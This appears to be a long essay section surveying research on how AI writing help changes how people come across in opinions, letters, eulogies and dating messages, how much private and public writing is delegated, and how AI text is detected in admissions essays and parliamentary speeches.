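In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals. For each one, they rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons and then wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their view. Writers made changes only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. Then 10,017 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers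 on 29 qualities. The table shows how much some average ratings changed when AI had helped the same writers.

| Quality | Change with AI help, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinions | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Readers also thought writers who had AI help were better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The odds of a reader taking someone for a native speaker were about four times higher with the help. Writers seemed more alike, because the help most changed how hesitant people came across. Someone whose own paragraph sounded unsure was rated 18 points more confident with help, while someone who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3.

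Writers liked the idea of seeming clearer and mostly disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. The AI paragraph made them seem both, but most still chose it.

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, which assumes that a person's own paragraph is more accurate. That is doubtful for some qualities. A shy person may hold a firm opinion but write about it timidly, and in about half the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The change in apparent background is harder to defend, because whether someone is a native speaker is a matter of fact.

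The impressions also affected what readers did. In a game with real money, each reader had 20p and could give some of it to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. Readers gave about 1.6p more to authors who had AI help, and 2.5p more where the AI had changed the impression most.

These were political opinions written for strangers. Tom already knows how educated Ruth is, but the changes in emotion could matter more between friends. If AI help makes people sound more hopeful and less angry, someone may not notice that a friend is furious with them or in trouble.

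### Whether it feels like one's own

People can feel that a text is theirs without having written it, and they can put their name on one that doesn't feel like theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) examines both in two 2022 experiments, one a few months before ChatGPT's release and one just after it. In the first, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways: writing one alone, changing up to 30 words of a GPT-3 postcard, choosing one of three GPT-3 postcards, or accepting the one GPT-3 produced. They then published the postcards on a website and filled in the author's name.

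In a study by Draxler and colleagues, the 30 participants mostly felt that the text belonged to the AI, whichever of three kinds of AI help they had. Yet for each kind, only six or seven mentioned AI as an author. One explained that people would be offended if they thought "I couldn't be bothered". The researchers named this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

The second study, with 96 people, shows that the gap depends partly on how people are asked about authorship. Participants chose the author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 credited it, while 79 credited a supposed human ghostwriter called Sasha. They felt more ownership of a postcard when they thought a program had written it than when they thought Sasha had, perhaps because a program seemed more like a tool. The postcards went to a website rather than a friend and described a trip nobody had taken, so participants had little reason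 to feel attached to them.

Later work suggests that whether writing feels like one's own depends on how people use the model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. About half of the 55 used it only a little, for information or advice, or not at all. They felt their essays were as much their own as people without access did. The heavy users thought their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Because people chose how much to use the model, the heavy users may have cared less about the essay from the start.

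Baumler's participants, by contrast, felt that their edited drafts represented them. They had supplied the details and worked on the style, which heavy users in the essay study didn't have to do. Draxler and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they felt more in control. This may reassure Ruth, but it doesn't help Tom much, since Ruth can feel in control of a note that no longer sounds like her.

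### Giving the program more to go on

Writers who want to keep their own style don't have to accept a program's default. Ruth could give it notes, tell it firmly to keep her voice, or show it some of her old letters, but each approach helps less than one might expect.

A writer's notes mainly determine the content of generated text. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, the average change in readers' ratings was 10.5 points when the model received only a number showing how much the writer agreed, and 10.2 when it received the writer's reasons. The change fell to about 5 or 6 when the model received a full paragraph to improve or rewrite. A model seems to keep much more of a writer's style when it starts from their sentences.

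Telling a model to preserve the author's voice has a modest effect. When van Nuenen asked models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the changes in style shrank by 32% on average. The models added fewer emotional words and longer words, but still removed many of the small words, like "I" and "the", that make up a large part of a person's style. Malik and Awan also told models to preserve the voice, but most of the features LUAR relied on were still lost.

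Röttger and colleagues tested several remedies for the risk that AI could make writers seem more extreme. Warning writers about it didn't make them edit more or like the AI text less. Instructing the model to keep the writer's position lowered the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be chance. Generating several versions and automatically picking the one closest to the writer's own position cut the shift to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph 49% of the time, down from 59%. These closer versions also made writers sound less clear and confident, and some writers missed those qualities.

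Old letters are the most promising material for getting a model to write like a particular person, because they show habits that the writer couldn't describe. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples by each of 400 ordinary writers and asked for a new text in the same style. The models came fairly close with news stories and emails but did badly with blogs and forum posts, which are closer to how friends write. Adding more samples helped only a little.

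Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with later models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, and counted an imitation as successful if it was as similar to the reviewer's own texts as two texts by the same person usually are. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying whole phrases and sentences from the samples, far more than people repeat themselves. A model that imitated Ruth this way might repeat "that awful van" in her next condolence letter.

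Newer models have since replaced all of these, and both tests gave the models only a few samples. Retraining a model on one person's writing can work better, according to research that Gupta and Ishihara cite. Draxler and colleagues retrained GPT-3 this way for half of their first group, and that half's postcards were somewhat closer to their own writing. Retraining made no clear difference to whether people felt the postcards were theirs, but with 15 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a difference.

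If a program copied Ruth's style perfectly, its messages would sound like her, but Tom could no longer take a familiar voice as a sign that she had written to him. Parents have the same problem with the early years educator whose program imitates her old observations.

For now, the safest approach is to write the message first and ask only for corrections, though even these can change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues had models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In an edit meant to fix only the grammar, a model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means the opposite. Malik and Awan found that a program could still recognise most writers after light correction, but this doesn't show that their meaning was preserved, so the writer should still read the corrected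 message before sending it.

### Whether people's own writing changes

All these studies examined texts that people wrote with help or that a program rewrote, so they don't show whether people write differently on their own afterwards.

There are a few hints that language models have a lasting influence on people's own language. Some of Draxler's participants felt that even the postcard they had written alone belonged partly to the AI, possibly because they had borrowed phrases from the generated ones they had just seen. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Yakura and others suggesting that people have begun to use language models' favourite expressions in speech. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts have grown fainter since language models arrived. The researchers say that familiarity with generated text might gradually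 change how people write, but they didn't test this, and many of the abstracts probably had direct help from a model.

For better evidence, researchers could train a program like LUAR on messages each person wrote before using an assistant, then give half the people an assistant for a year and ask the other half to do without. Every few months, everyone would write something without help, including a letter to a friend, since someone might pick up a model's style at work but not use it at home. Suppose the program recognised 80% of each group's unassisted texts at the start, but only 60% of the assistant group's and 74% of the other group's at the end. The second group's decline would show how much people's writing changes anyway, and the 14-point difference between the groups would probably be due to the assistant.

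The texts should also have moved towards the model's habits, such as fewer contractions and more dashes. Finally, the first group would give up the assistant for several months to see whether their old style came back or the change lasted. The hardest part would be finding people willing to go without an assistant for a year, since many phones and email programs now offer suggestions by default.

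## How much private writing is handed over, from texts to eulogies

Many phones and email programs offer to write for people by default, but not everyone accepts. To judge how generated text affects friendships and families, researchers would want to know how many personal messages a program writes, how much of each it writes, and what the sender would have done without it. Surveys are weak evidence because people forget small uses and may hide embarrassing ones. The requests people type into chatbots are stronger evidence, but they seldom show whether anyone sent the result.

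### What people ask chatbots to write

OpenAI published the largest count in September 2025. Its researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations that adults held on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each into 24 kinds of request, and no person read them. Roughly 28% asked for help with writing. According to the Ars Technica article *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, 10.6% of all messages asked ChatGPT to edit or criticise a text, 8% to produce personal writing or communication, 4.5% to translate and 1.4% to write fiction. The remaining 3.6% or so asked for arguments and summaries.

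ChatGPT users sent around 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 8% would be about 200 million. But most were probably nothing like a condolence note. The category includes help with emails and social media posts, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, so a polite email to a landlord counts. About 27% of all messages were work-related by then, and about 40% of those concerned writing, so work accounted for nearly half of all writing requests.

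The category also leaves out some plainly personal writing. If Ruth pasted in her own note to Tom and asked for a better version, that would count as editing. A birthday poem would count as fiction. The phone that suggests "his kindness and warmth" and the assistant that answers Tom before Ruth has read his message needn't involve ChatGPT. Only the note written from her jottings and the note written from a one-line request would fall within the 8%, which includes both without separating them.

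OpenAI's researchers concluded that about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change the user's own text rather than produce something new. They counted requests for arguments and summaries as changes to the user's text, but their instructions to the sorting model define such requests as ones on "topics not provided in detail by the user" (reprinted in Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*). Editing and translation alone make up about 54% of writing requests, which is still a majority. That figure covers all writing, however, and the share could be higher or lower for personal writing such as condolences.

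Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing requests still more than tripled. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work-related messages kept falling until December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series to September 2026 and finds that writing comes up more often at work than outside it. Its topic categories are broad, so a wedding toast and a cover letter both count as writing.

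### Conversations that users gave to researchers

Outside researchers can look more closely when users hand over their whole chat history. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) obtained 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks. Most were young, and two-thirds were men. Ma and colleagues' Australian data come from WildChat, a free chatbot service whose users agree to let researchers record what they type.

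| Data | Period | Share about writing | Share for personal messages, emails and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 count, worldwide | May 2024 to June 2025 | 28% | 8% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, four countries | December 2022 to February 2026 | 21.5% | Highest in Nigeria |
| Ma and colleagues, Australia | April 2023 to July 2025 | 33% | Under 6% |

The Australian users were the most likely to ask the chatbot to produce something. They did so in about 75% of their conversations, compared with about 40% in OpenAI's worldwide data. But they mostly wanted translation, fiction and editing. Requests for personal messages, arguments and summaries together made up about 7.5%. That figure may be low because people who know that researchers are recording them may take private requests, such as help with a breakup text, elsewhere.

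When the Australian users did ask for a personal message, they went back and forth with the chatbot 2.6 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for a translation. At least some of them didn't take the first draft, but the average could equally come from a few people who revised many times and others who accepted at once.

In the four-country data, the share of conversations that delegated a task stayed roughly flat for three years, except in Nigeria, where it rose. Among people with long histories, it fell by three percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. For the same people, the share of conversations devoted to what the researchers call expressing (sharing feelings, statements or reflections) rose by 13.7 points. By the end, expressing made up about a fifth of conversations in every country.

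That fifth is too high. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that only 35% of the conversations the sorting program had labelled expressive really were, and that the program had caught 78% of the expressive conversations. Correcting for both errors lowers the share to about 9%. This figure is rough because the sample had only 194 conversations, but a rise among the same users is harder to dismiss. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which studied 825,000 exchanges from 300 users in the United States and four European countries, also found that people disclosed more, and more varied, personal information over time.

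One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country, and in nearly all of them the user also asked for something. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell whether people have learned that giving context gets them better answers or whether newer models lead them to share more.

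Either way, the habit could change generated messages. Someone who tells the program the whole story of a quarrel and then asks for an apology gets a text with real details, more like the note from Ruth's jottings than the one from her one-line request. But they have also told the program a story they might otherwise have told a friend. Critics who worry about friendship may have more reason to worry about that than about the apology.

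### Texts, arguments and breakups

These counts don't separate breakup texts from messages about parking. The most vivid evidence about personal messages comes from Olivia Tai's confession box. An Associated Press article republished by ABC News describes a purple box on a folding table in a San Francisco square, beside a sign that read "Confession box: Everyone has an AI secret." Tai has repeated the project more than a dozen times there and in New York and Denver. Besides the slips about the breakup text and the boyfriend, others admitted giving AI too much of their work or asking it where to go on a first date.

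The box held dozens of slips, but nobody knows how many people walked past it with nothing to confess. Because the sign asked for secrets, it would have attracted people who felt awkward about what they had done, and missed those who had happily used a chatbot to tell a flatmate about the bins. The slips are good evidence that people do these things, but we can't use them to estimate how many do.

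Most everyday texts raise no issue, because nobody reads "running ten minutes late" as an expression of the sender's character, and phones have suggested such replies for years. Expectations change when a couple argue. One slip read "I used AI to win an argument. Lol, not proud, but I won." The other person presumably thought they were arguing only with their partner. Couples also learn from arguments what really bothers each other, and someone can win with a program's answers without learning that.

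In a breakup, the person being left wants to know why, and may reread the message for weeks. A generated message that would suit any couple tells them very little. The sender loses less by using one, since they are ending the relationship anyway. But some people who ask a program for a breakup text would otherwise have sent something cruel or stopped answering. Help with writing a short, firm message could also matter a great deal to someone who is frightened of their partner.

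### Dating messages

Two people who have matched on a dating app know almost nothing about each other except what they write, and the economists' theory predicts the most harm in that situation. OpenAI's count doesn't show how often people use a language model on dating apps. A request to draft an opening line would fall under personal messages, and a request for advice about a match who doesn't reply would fall under relationships and personal reflection, which made up 1.9% of messages.

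People on dating apps probably don't expect every word to be written without help. Friends have always helped with profiles, and a love coach helped Grace Weaver with hers long before chatbots could. But people do expect the jokes to come from the person they are going to meet, because banter gives them a sense of what that person is like to be with. If a program writes it, they get a false impression. They usually find out at the first meeting and lose only an evening, but the false impression can last longer, as with the person who had ChatGPT write every text to a boyfriend.

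Shy people may gain most from suggested opening lines on dating apps. If a line leads to a meeting in person, they then have to speak for themselves, and the other person can judge them fairly. But the gain depends on others not doing the same. On Freelancer.com, applications per job roughly doubled after ChatGPT's release, and employers learned less from each one. If everyone on a dating app can send thirty charming messages in the time one used to take, a shy person's message will be one of hundreds, and the people receiving them may stop reading.

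### Cards and letters

TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards* reports a November 2026 survey of 2,000 adults, in which about one in eight said they had used AI tools to help write sentimental messages in their cards. The article gives this as 8.3 million people, which seems to be based on the whole population, including children. One in eight of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would be about 7 million.

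The question was broad because "help" covers both using AI to spark an idea and having it write the whole message. TechRadar also quotes a psychologist who warns that the two are very different. Someone who had once asked for a rhyme could truthfully have said yes.

A year earlier, the Royal Mail surveyed 2,000 UK adults who celebrate Christmas. According to The Hoot Leeds, a local news site, 11% planned to use AI for their messages. As Britain's postal service, the Royal Mail has an interest in people talking about cards. The difference between its 11% and the later poll's one in eight doesn't show that use grew, because the Royal Mail asked what people planned for one Christmas, while the later poll asked what they had ever done. Even if the questions had been identical, a gap of a point and a half between two samples of this size could be chance.

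Swansea Bay News also reports the Royal Mail's finding that 57% of people under 55 planned to turn to AI for guidance, against 14% of those over 55. The figure for everyone has to lie between those two, so it can't be 11%. Presumably these people were answering a wider question, perhaps one that also covered gifts and parties. The same article says men were 67% more likely than women to use AI for festive wishes. If the sample had equal numbers of each, an overall figure of 11% would mean about 14% of men and 8% of women.

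IPC's *Nearly 8 million Brits predicted to send AI penned Christmas cards* (2025) reports a Royal Mail finding that 78% of people thought handwritten cards more meaningful than digital greetings, and the figure in the 2026 poll was similar, at 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that recipients mind generated messages, because people can copy a chatbot's message onto a card by hand. More than 60% of 18- to 24-year-olds also thought they could probably tell if AI had written a card, although readers in experiments mostly do no better than guessing.

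Less is lost by generating a Christmas message than by generating most other personal messages, since the card usually comes with a printed verse and nobody expects much originality next to it. The valuable part is often the news. A great-aunt who hears from a branch of the family once a year wants to read that "Sam has started school and the dog had another operation", and a program can't include that unless the sender provides it. If the sender asks for something warm and gets three sentences about the magic of the season, the news may not fit on the card.

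Letters differ from texts because people write so few of them. On one of the San Francisco slips, someone admitted to using AI to write a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's 80th birthday. A card would have been acceptable, so choosing a letter suggested that the writer had more to say. The grandmother may have kept it. Texts scroll out of view within days, but families find letters after a death and read them as evidence of who loved whom.

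Still, this writer may hardly have known the grandmother. Perhaps they could have offered only a few generic kind lines or a letter based on the girlfriend's stories, and a program could make those read well. Sarah Newman, who worked with Tai on the project, thinks people overrate polished writing. "Personal messages don't need to be perfect," she told the Associated Press, and she considers their imperfections part of their charm.

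### Vows and toasts

There seems to be no good count of AI-generated wedding vows. The cases that become public are ones somebody found striking or upsetting, such as that of a newlywed who discovered that her partner had used AI to write his. Experiments show that people harshly judge a groom who uses ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many grooms do.

Self-written vows carry perhaps the clearest expectation of any personal writing that the speaker chose the words, because the couple turned down a traditional text to write their own. The argument that generated words are better than silence is also weak here, because a groom who can't write his own vows can repeat the traditional ones, as most people always have, and nobody will think less of him.

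Part of what he would lose is the thinking. Someone who writes his own vows has to decide what he is prepared to promise. A program asked for moving vows may well produce "I will always put your dreams before my own", which sounds lovely. Someone who had to come up with that sentence himself might wonder whether he meant it, and what would happen if he and his partner both got good job offers in the same year.

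Guests are more forgiving of toasts. They suspect that the best man found his opening joke online, and they don't care as long as his story about the couple is true. He has to know the couple, and many of the guests can tell if he doesn't. A program can put the story into a better order with little loss, but it can also invent a charming detail, and he may not learn that it's false until he gives the toast.

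Melissa Buckley took a lighter kind of help from ChatGPT, putting its points into her own words in a video message for her stepson's wedding. OpenAI would probably count her request the same way as that of a man who read out ChatGPT's speech from his phone.

### Condolences, eulogies and obituaries

Nobody seems to have counted generated condolence notes either. People expect less of a sympathy note than of a love letter, and a printed card with a signature is polite. Many notes say roughly the same thing, but receiving a lot of them can be a comfort because it shows how many people noticed the loss.

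A few notes also include things the family didn't know about the dead person. Tom knows his father as a father, so he may never have heard how patient the man was when Ruth stalled the van on a hill for the fourth time, and nobody else is likely to tell him. If Ruth sends the note generated from her one-line request, it will comfort Tom, but he won't hear the story. If she writes the note herself and has the program polish it, he will still hear the story unless the program cuts it.

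Eulogies depend even more on such stories. Mourners want to recognise the person who died and to hear from somebody who knew them. They seem less concerned with who wrote the sentences. Ministers and funeral celebrants often give a eulogy for someone they never met, after an hour with the family, and people thank them for it. But everyone present knows how the celebrant got the material, while a daughter at the lectern gives no hint of how she got hers.

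Much of what a family gains from a eulogy comes before the funeral, when relatives call one another to check a date and end up talking for an hour. Tori McCun still talked with her siblings, because ChatGPT asked her questions and she went to them for the answers. That benefit would have been lost if she had asked for a eulogy for a kind, hard-working father who loved fishing and received one thirty seconds later. Her case also suggests that one sibling's decision to use a program concerns the others, since the speech was for her sisters' father too, and they remained uneasy.

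Without help, a grieving person might say a few halting sentences, or leave the eulogy to a cousin or the minister. A generated eulogy may therefore replace a shorter one, or someone else's, more often than a better one by the same person. This is a guess, and it probably doesn't hold for people who would have stayed up all night and written a good one themselves.

Obituaries depend least on the writer's own voice. They are usually unsigned and in the third person, and families have long given the facts to a funeral director or newspaper that wrote the notice for them. Few readers take "she is survived by two sons" as an expression of feeling. The danger is factual error, because an obituary becomes part of the public record and descendants may rely on it decades later. A program that invents a regiment, a degree or a "long battle" does more harm in an obituary than in a card, and a family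 in its first week of grief will find it hard to spot the mistake.

### Messages replaced and messages added

Even an accurate figure, such as one in eight, can't settle whether generated text is weakening personal bonds, because it doesn't show what people would otherwise have sent. Suppose three friends each send Tom a generated note. The first would otherwise have written to him about the van, so the generated note is a loss for Tom. The second would have sent nothing, so the note is a gain. The third would have signed a printed card, so very little has changed.

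Almost no data separates messages people would have sent anyway from those they send only because a program helped. The closest are the Christmas polls, which found that 19% of people, and 31% of 18- to 24-year-olds, don't know what to write in cards. An opinion article from the radio station LBC sees this as a case for AI, because the program is doing its job if it helps get a card sent. But people who don't know what to write usually put "Happy Christmas, love Jo" and post the card anyway, so for them the program only adds to the message. YouGov's *What are Britons doing for Christmas in 2026* (2026) reports that sending cards is in decline, which leaves more unsent cards that a program could help with. Nobody has shown that programs lead people to send them.

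In an experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, people given suggested replies sent 10.2% more messages a minute, and suggestions made up 14.3% of their messages. At those rates, someone who would have typed 100 messages without suggestions would send about 110 in the same time, of which about 16 would be suggestions and 94 their own. So roughly 10 of the 16 suggestions would be extra messages, and 6 would replace messages the person would have typed.

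This is encouraging for people who see the tools as help, but it doesn't carry over easily to personal writing. The participants were strangers whom the researchers had paired up to talk, so they had little choice but to talk. An extra "Sounds good!" in a chat about policy is also much easier to write than an extra letter to a widow. The random assignment is useful because it makes it possible to compare what similar people send with and without help.

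Pollsters could learn something more cheaply by asking people to think of the last personal message they sent with a program's help, and whether they would otherwise have written their own, sent something shorter, used a printed card or sent nothing. Some answers would be biased. A man who uses AI for his mother's birthday message every year might prefer to believe that he would otherwise have written her a page or, if he feels guilty, that he could not have written anything. But even biased answers would show whether what people would have done without AI differs between vows and Christmas cards, which nobody knows at present.

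Extra messages aren't always welcome, either. Birthday reminders on social networks have already made greetings almost effortless to send, and many people now get dozens from acquaintances who would never have remembered the date. If an assistant drafts a friendly birthday message to Tom about the van, and Ruth only has to tap "send", he gets a message she wouldn't otherwise have sent. Tom might be pleased to get it, but he might have been more pleased to get a call in a year when she remembered by herself.

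## How much public writing is handed over: essays, sermons and political speeches

Someone who receives a birthday message from a friend can judge it against years of friendship. An admissions officer or a voter has far less to compare a text with, and may never meet the person who signed it. But public writing is easier to study than private messages. Parliaments publish their debates and campaign websites publish their petitions, so researchers can check thousands of texts for signs of a language model. A high count of such texts matters less when the audience never expected the speaker's own words.

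### Application essays

One of the most detailed counts is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words, on subjects such as their motives and plans for public service, and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023 the statement explicitly ruled out generative AI.

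The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial program that detects generated text, and counted only those it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, so it rarely misclassifies human writing. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

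The 56% figure probably understates rule-breaking, because detectors miss some generated text and the researchers left out lighter uses that the programme also prohibited. It is a weaker measure of how much of their writing applicants handed over, because GPTZero classes an essay that a person wrote and a model then rewrote with one that a model wrote from a one-line request. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 flagged essays on average, so they wrote just over half of their essays without that much help.

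Isley and colleagues also cite older, lower figures from undergraduate admissions. In a 2024 survey, 30% of college applicants said they had used generative AI to help with their personal essays, and about 6% of all applicants said they had used it to produce a final draft. Another study estimated that models wrote 8 to 10% of the text in essays sent to one engineering school in the year after ChatGPT's release.

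Admissions officers read such essays to judge how well applicants write, why they want a place and whether they suit the programme. They expect the applicant's own words, although teachers and mentors have always helped. To measure how AI changed the essays, Isley and colleagues had a language model mark them on seven qualities and weighted its marks to match those of five admissions officers. Quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved most, while answers to the question and evidence of leadership improved less. This is roughly what defenders of assisted writing would hope for, since the applicants who gained most were often writing in a second language.

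The improvement didn't help applicants get in. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, the chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each flagged essay. Most of that gap came from differences between the applicants. Among people with similar grades, test scores, references and several hundred other characteristics, the gap shrank to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 for a typical AI user. Among those whose essays were also of similar quality, it was 2.6 points, or about 6 for a typical user. Differences not recorded in the files could explain part of the remaining gap.

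The admissions office didn't run detection software, so any penalty must have come from readers' own suspicions. The researchers gave the five officers up to 100 essays each, about half of them probably generated, and asked how likely each was to be AI-written. GPTZero had flagged 68% of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI-written and cleared 70% of those they thought more likely to be human. These figures imply that the officers suspected roughly 72% of the generated essays and 34% of the human ones.

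That is much better than guessing, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting anyone. If only one essay in ten were generated and officers suspected essays at the same rates, about four in five suspected essays would be human-written. Officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for quality. Whether GPTZero had flagged the essay made no clear difference. An applicant who writes unusually smooth prose without help might therefore lose as many marks as one who generated it.

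After seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process. Officers could still learn about an applicant's work and plans from the essays, but the essays were now much weaker evidence of how the applicant writes.

### School essays

A teacher who sets an essay on why Macbeth kills Duncan already knows the answer, and reads the essays to find out what each pupil can do. Writing the essay also gives pupils practice in choosing an argument and putting it in order. If a program writes it, the teacher is misled about the pupil's ability and the pupil misses the practice. The critics' complaint about losing the work of finding words is therefore stronger for school essays than for condolence notes.

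New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted generative AI in September 2026. New York banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These measures cover much more than essays, but New York's age limit makes sense for writing, since a twelve-year-old is still learning to build a paragraph.

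A district can block chatbots on school laptops, but it can't supervise homework done at home. Most applicants to the master's programme in 2025 broke a clear rule that they had signed a promise to follow. Teachers who want to know what pupils can do unaided have to watch them write or ask them about the essay afterwards. Economists would expect both methods to become more valuable as written evidence becomes easier to produce.

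### Counting generated speeches

In September 2026 The Economist estimated how much speech in several parliaments was AI-generated. According to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press, the magazine ran contributions of more than 100 words from the official records through a detector called Pangram, which flagged as much as 20% of what members of Canada's House of Commons said in late 2025. *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a version of The Economist's article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, gives the figure for British parliamentary debates as about one word in ten.

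In *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("digital asbestos" is his name for AI), the Canadian political journalist Smith (2026) thought the Canadian figure seemed high. Detectors make mistakes. Canadian MPs were reciting stock phrases from their leaders' offices long before chatbots existed, and a detector might mistake that kind of prose for a model's.

In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) paired 300 pre-ChatGPT extracts from debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, with later extracts of similar length from the same type of business. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged none of the earlier extracts, so formal political prose doesn't seem to trigger it. It flagged 43 of the later ones as wholly or partly generated. The share was 1% in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. Each percentage is based on only about 100 extracts, so the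 last could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 37%.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built their own detector for written statements to the British parliament and motions proposed by members of the Swedish parliament. They avoided spoken debates because the detector needs model-written imitations to train on, and it is hard to get a model to imitate spontaneous speech. For each country they took 1,400 texts from before the chatbot era, had a model summarise them, and had models write new versions from the summaries.

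The detector compares how often each word, or pair of neighbouring words, occurs in the two sets. If G is the number of times it occurs in generated texts and H the number in human ones, its starting weight is:

(G − H) / (G + H)

A word that occurs 30 times in the generated texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of 0.5, and a word with those counts reversed starts with −0.5. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. To judge a new text, it adds up the weights of the text's words and pairs, plus a small constant, and flags the text if the total is zero or more. No single word can determine the result, and anyone who disputes it can see which words contributed.

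| Texts | Who counted | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged most recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh debates, extracts wholly or partly generated | Allen | 0% | 27%, after the 2026 election |
| UK written statements, at least one paragraph | Suvanto and colleagues | 2.4% in 2021 | 15.5% in early 2026 |
| UK written statements, judged as a whole | Suvanto and colleagues | 0.1% in 2021 | 2.1% in early 2026 |
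| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | Suvanto and colleagues | 1.0% in 2021–22 | 9.4% in 2025–26 |
| Swedish motions, judged as a whole | Suvanto and colleagues | 0.03% in 2021–22 | 6.5% in 2025–26 |

The figures from before ChatGPT approximate the detector's false alarm rate, since hardly anyone in parliament could have been using a model then. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted passages. At the 2021 rate, about 100 of those would be false alarms. The rate may also change over time, since it was 3.5% in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that November. Neither the false alarms nor a change in their rate is large enough to explain the jump to 15.5%.

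In Sweden, most of the motions with a flagged paragraph seem to be generated more or less throughout. In Britain, people seem to insert a generated paragraph into a statement that they or their staff otherwise wrote. None of the documents disclosed the use of AI, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international association of parliaments, recommends labelling it.

A British Labour MP told PoliticsHome that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" during speeches, listening for phrases such as "I rise to speak in support of", which the program often opens with. The website found that members said "I rise to speak" 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, against 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2024 figure is low partly because a general election interrupted the parliamentary year, and some of the 2025 rise may come from new members copying the phrase from one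 another. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the phrase was familiar enough by then for the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat to mock Labour members in the Commons for reading out "ChatGPT generated press releases".

### Speechwriters, human and otherwise

Canadian MPs disagree about whether using AI for speeches matters. Ben Carr told The Canadian Press that he wants to speak in his own voice and that generating an entire speech would be "somewhat problematic", but he saw nothing wrong with using AI to collect one's thoughts. Luc Berthold uses it for research and would keep a really good sentence it wrote, but he finds that it usually can't express him, because Quebecers "have a lot of emotion, and AI doesn't have any".

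People listening to political speeches can't have expected purely personal words even before chatbots. Smith points out that backbench MPs in Canada can read out speeches written by civil servants on certain bills, which he finds scandalous. He suspects that these civil servants now pass the work to a chatbot. If so, the MP still delivers somebody else's words, and the person who has stopped writing is an official the public never knew about. Smith would ban prepared speeches altogether, which would remove the human ghostwriter along with the chatbot.

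In Goffman's terms, a politician is still the principal of a speech that an adviser wrote. Nyilasy (2026) borrows the idea of the ghost from political speechwriting in *Ghost Framing Theory*, an account of how founders use AI to pitch to investors. He says that people hide their use of AI, as they hide ghostwriters, for fear of stigma. This is less true of politics than of most fields, since governments employ speechwriters openly and some of them become famous.

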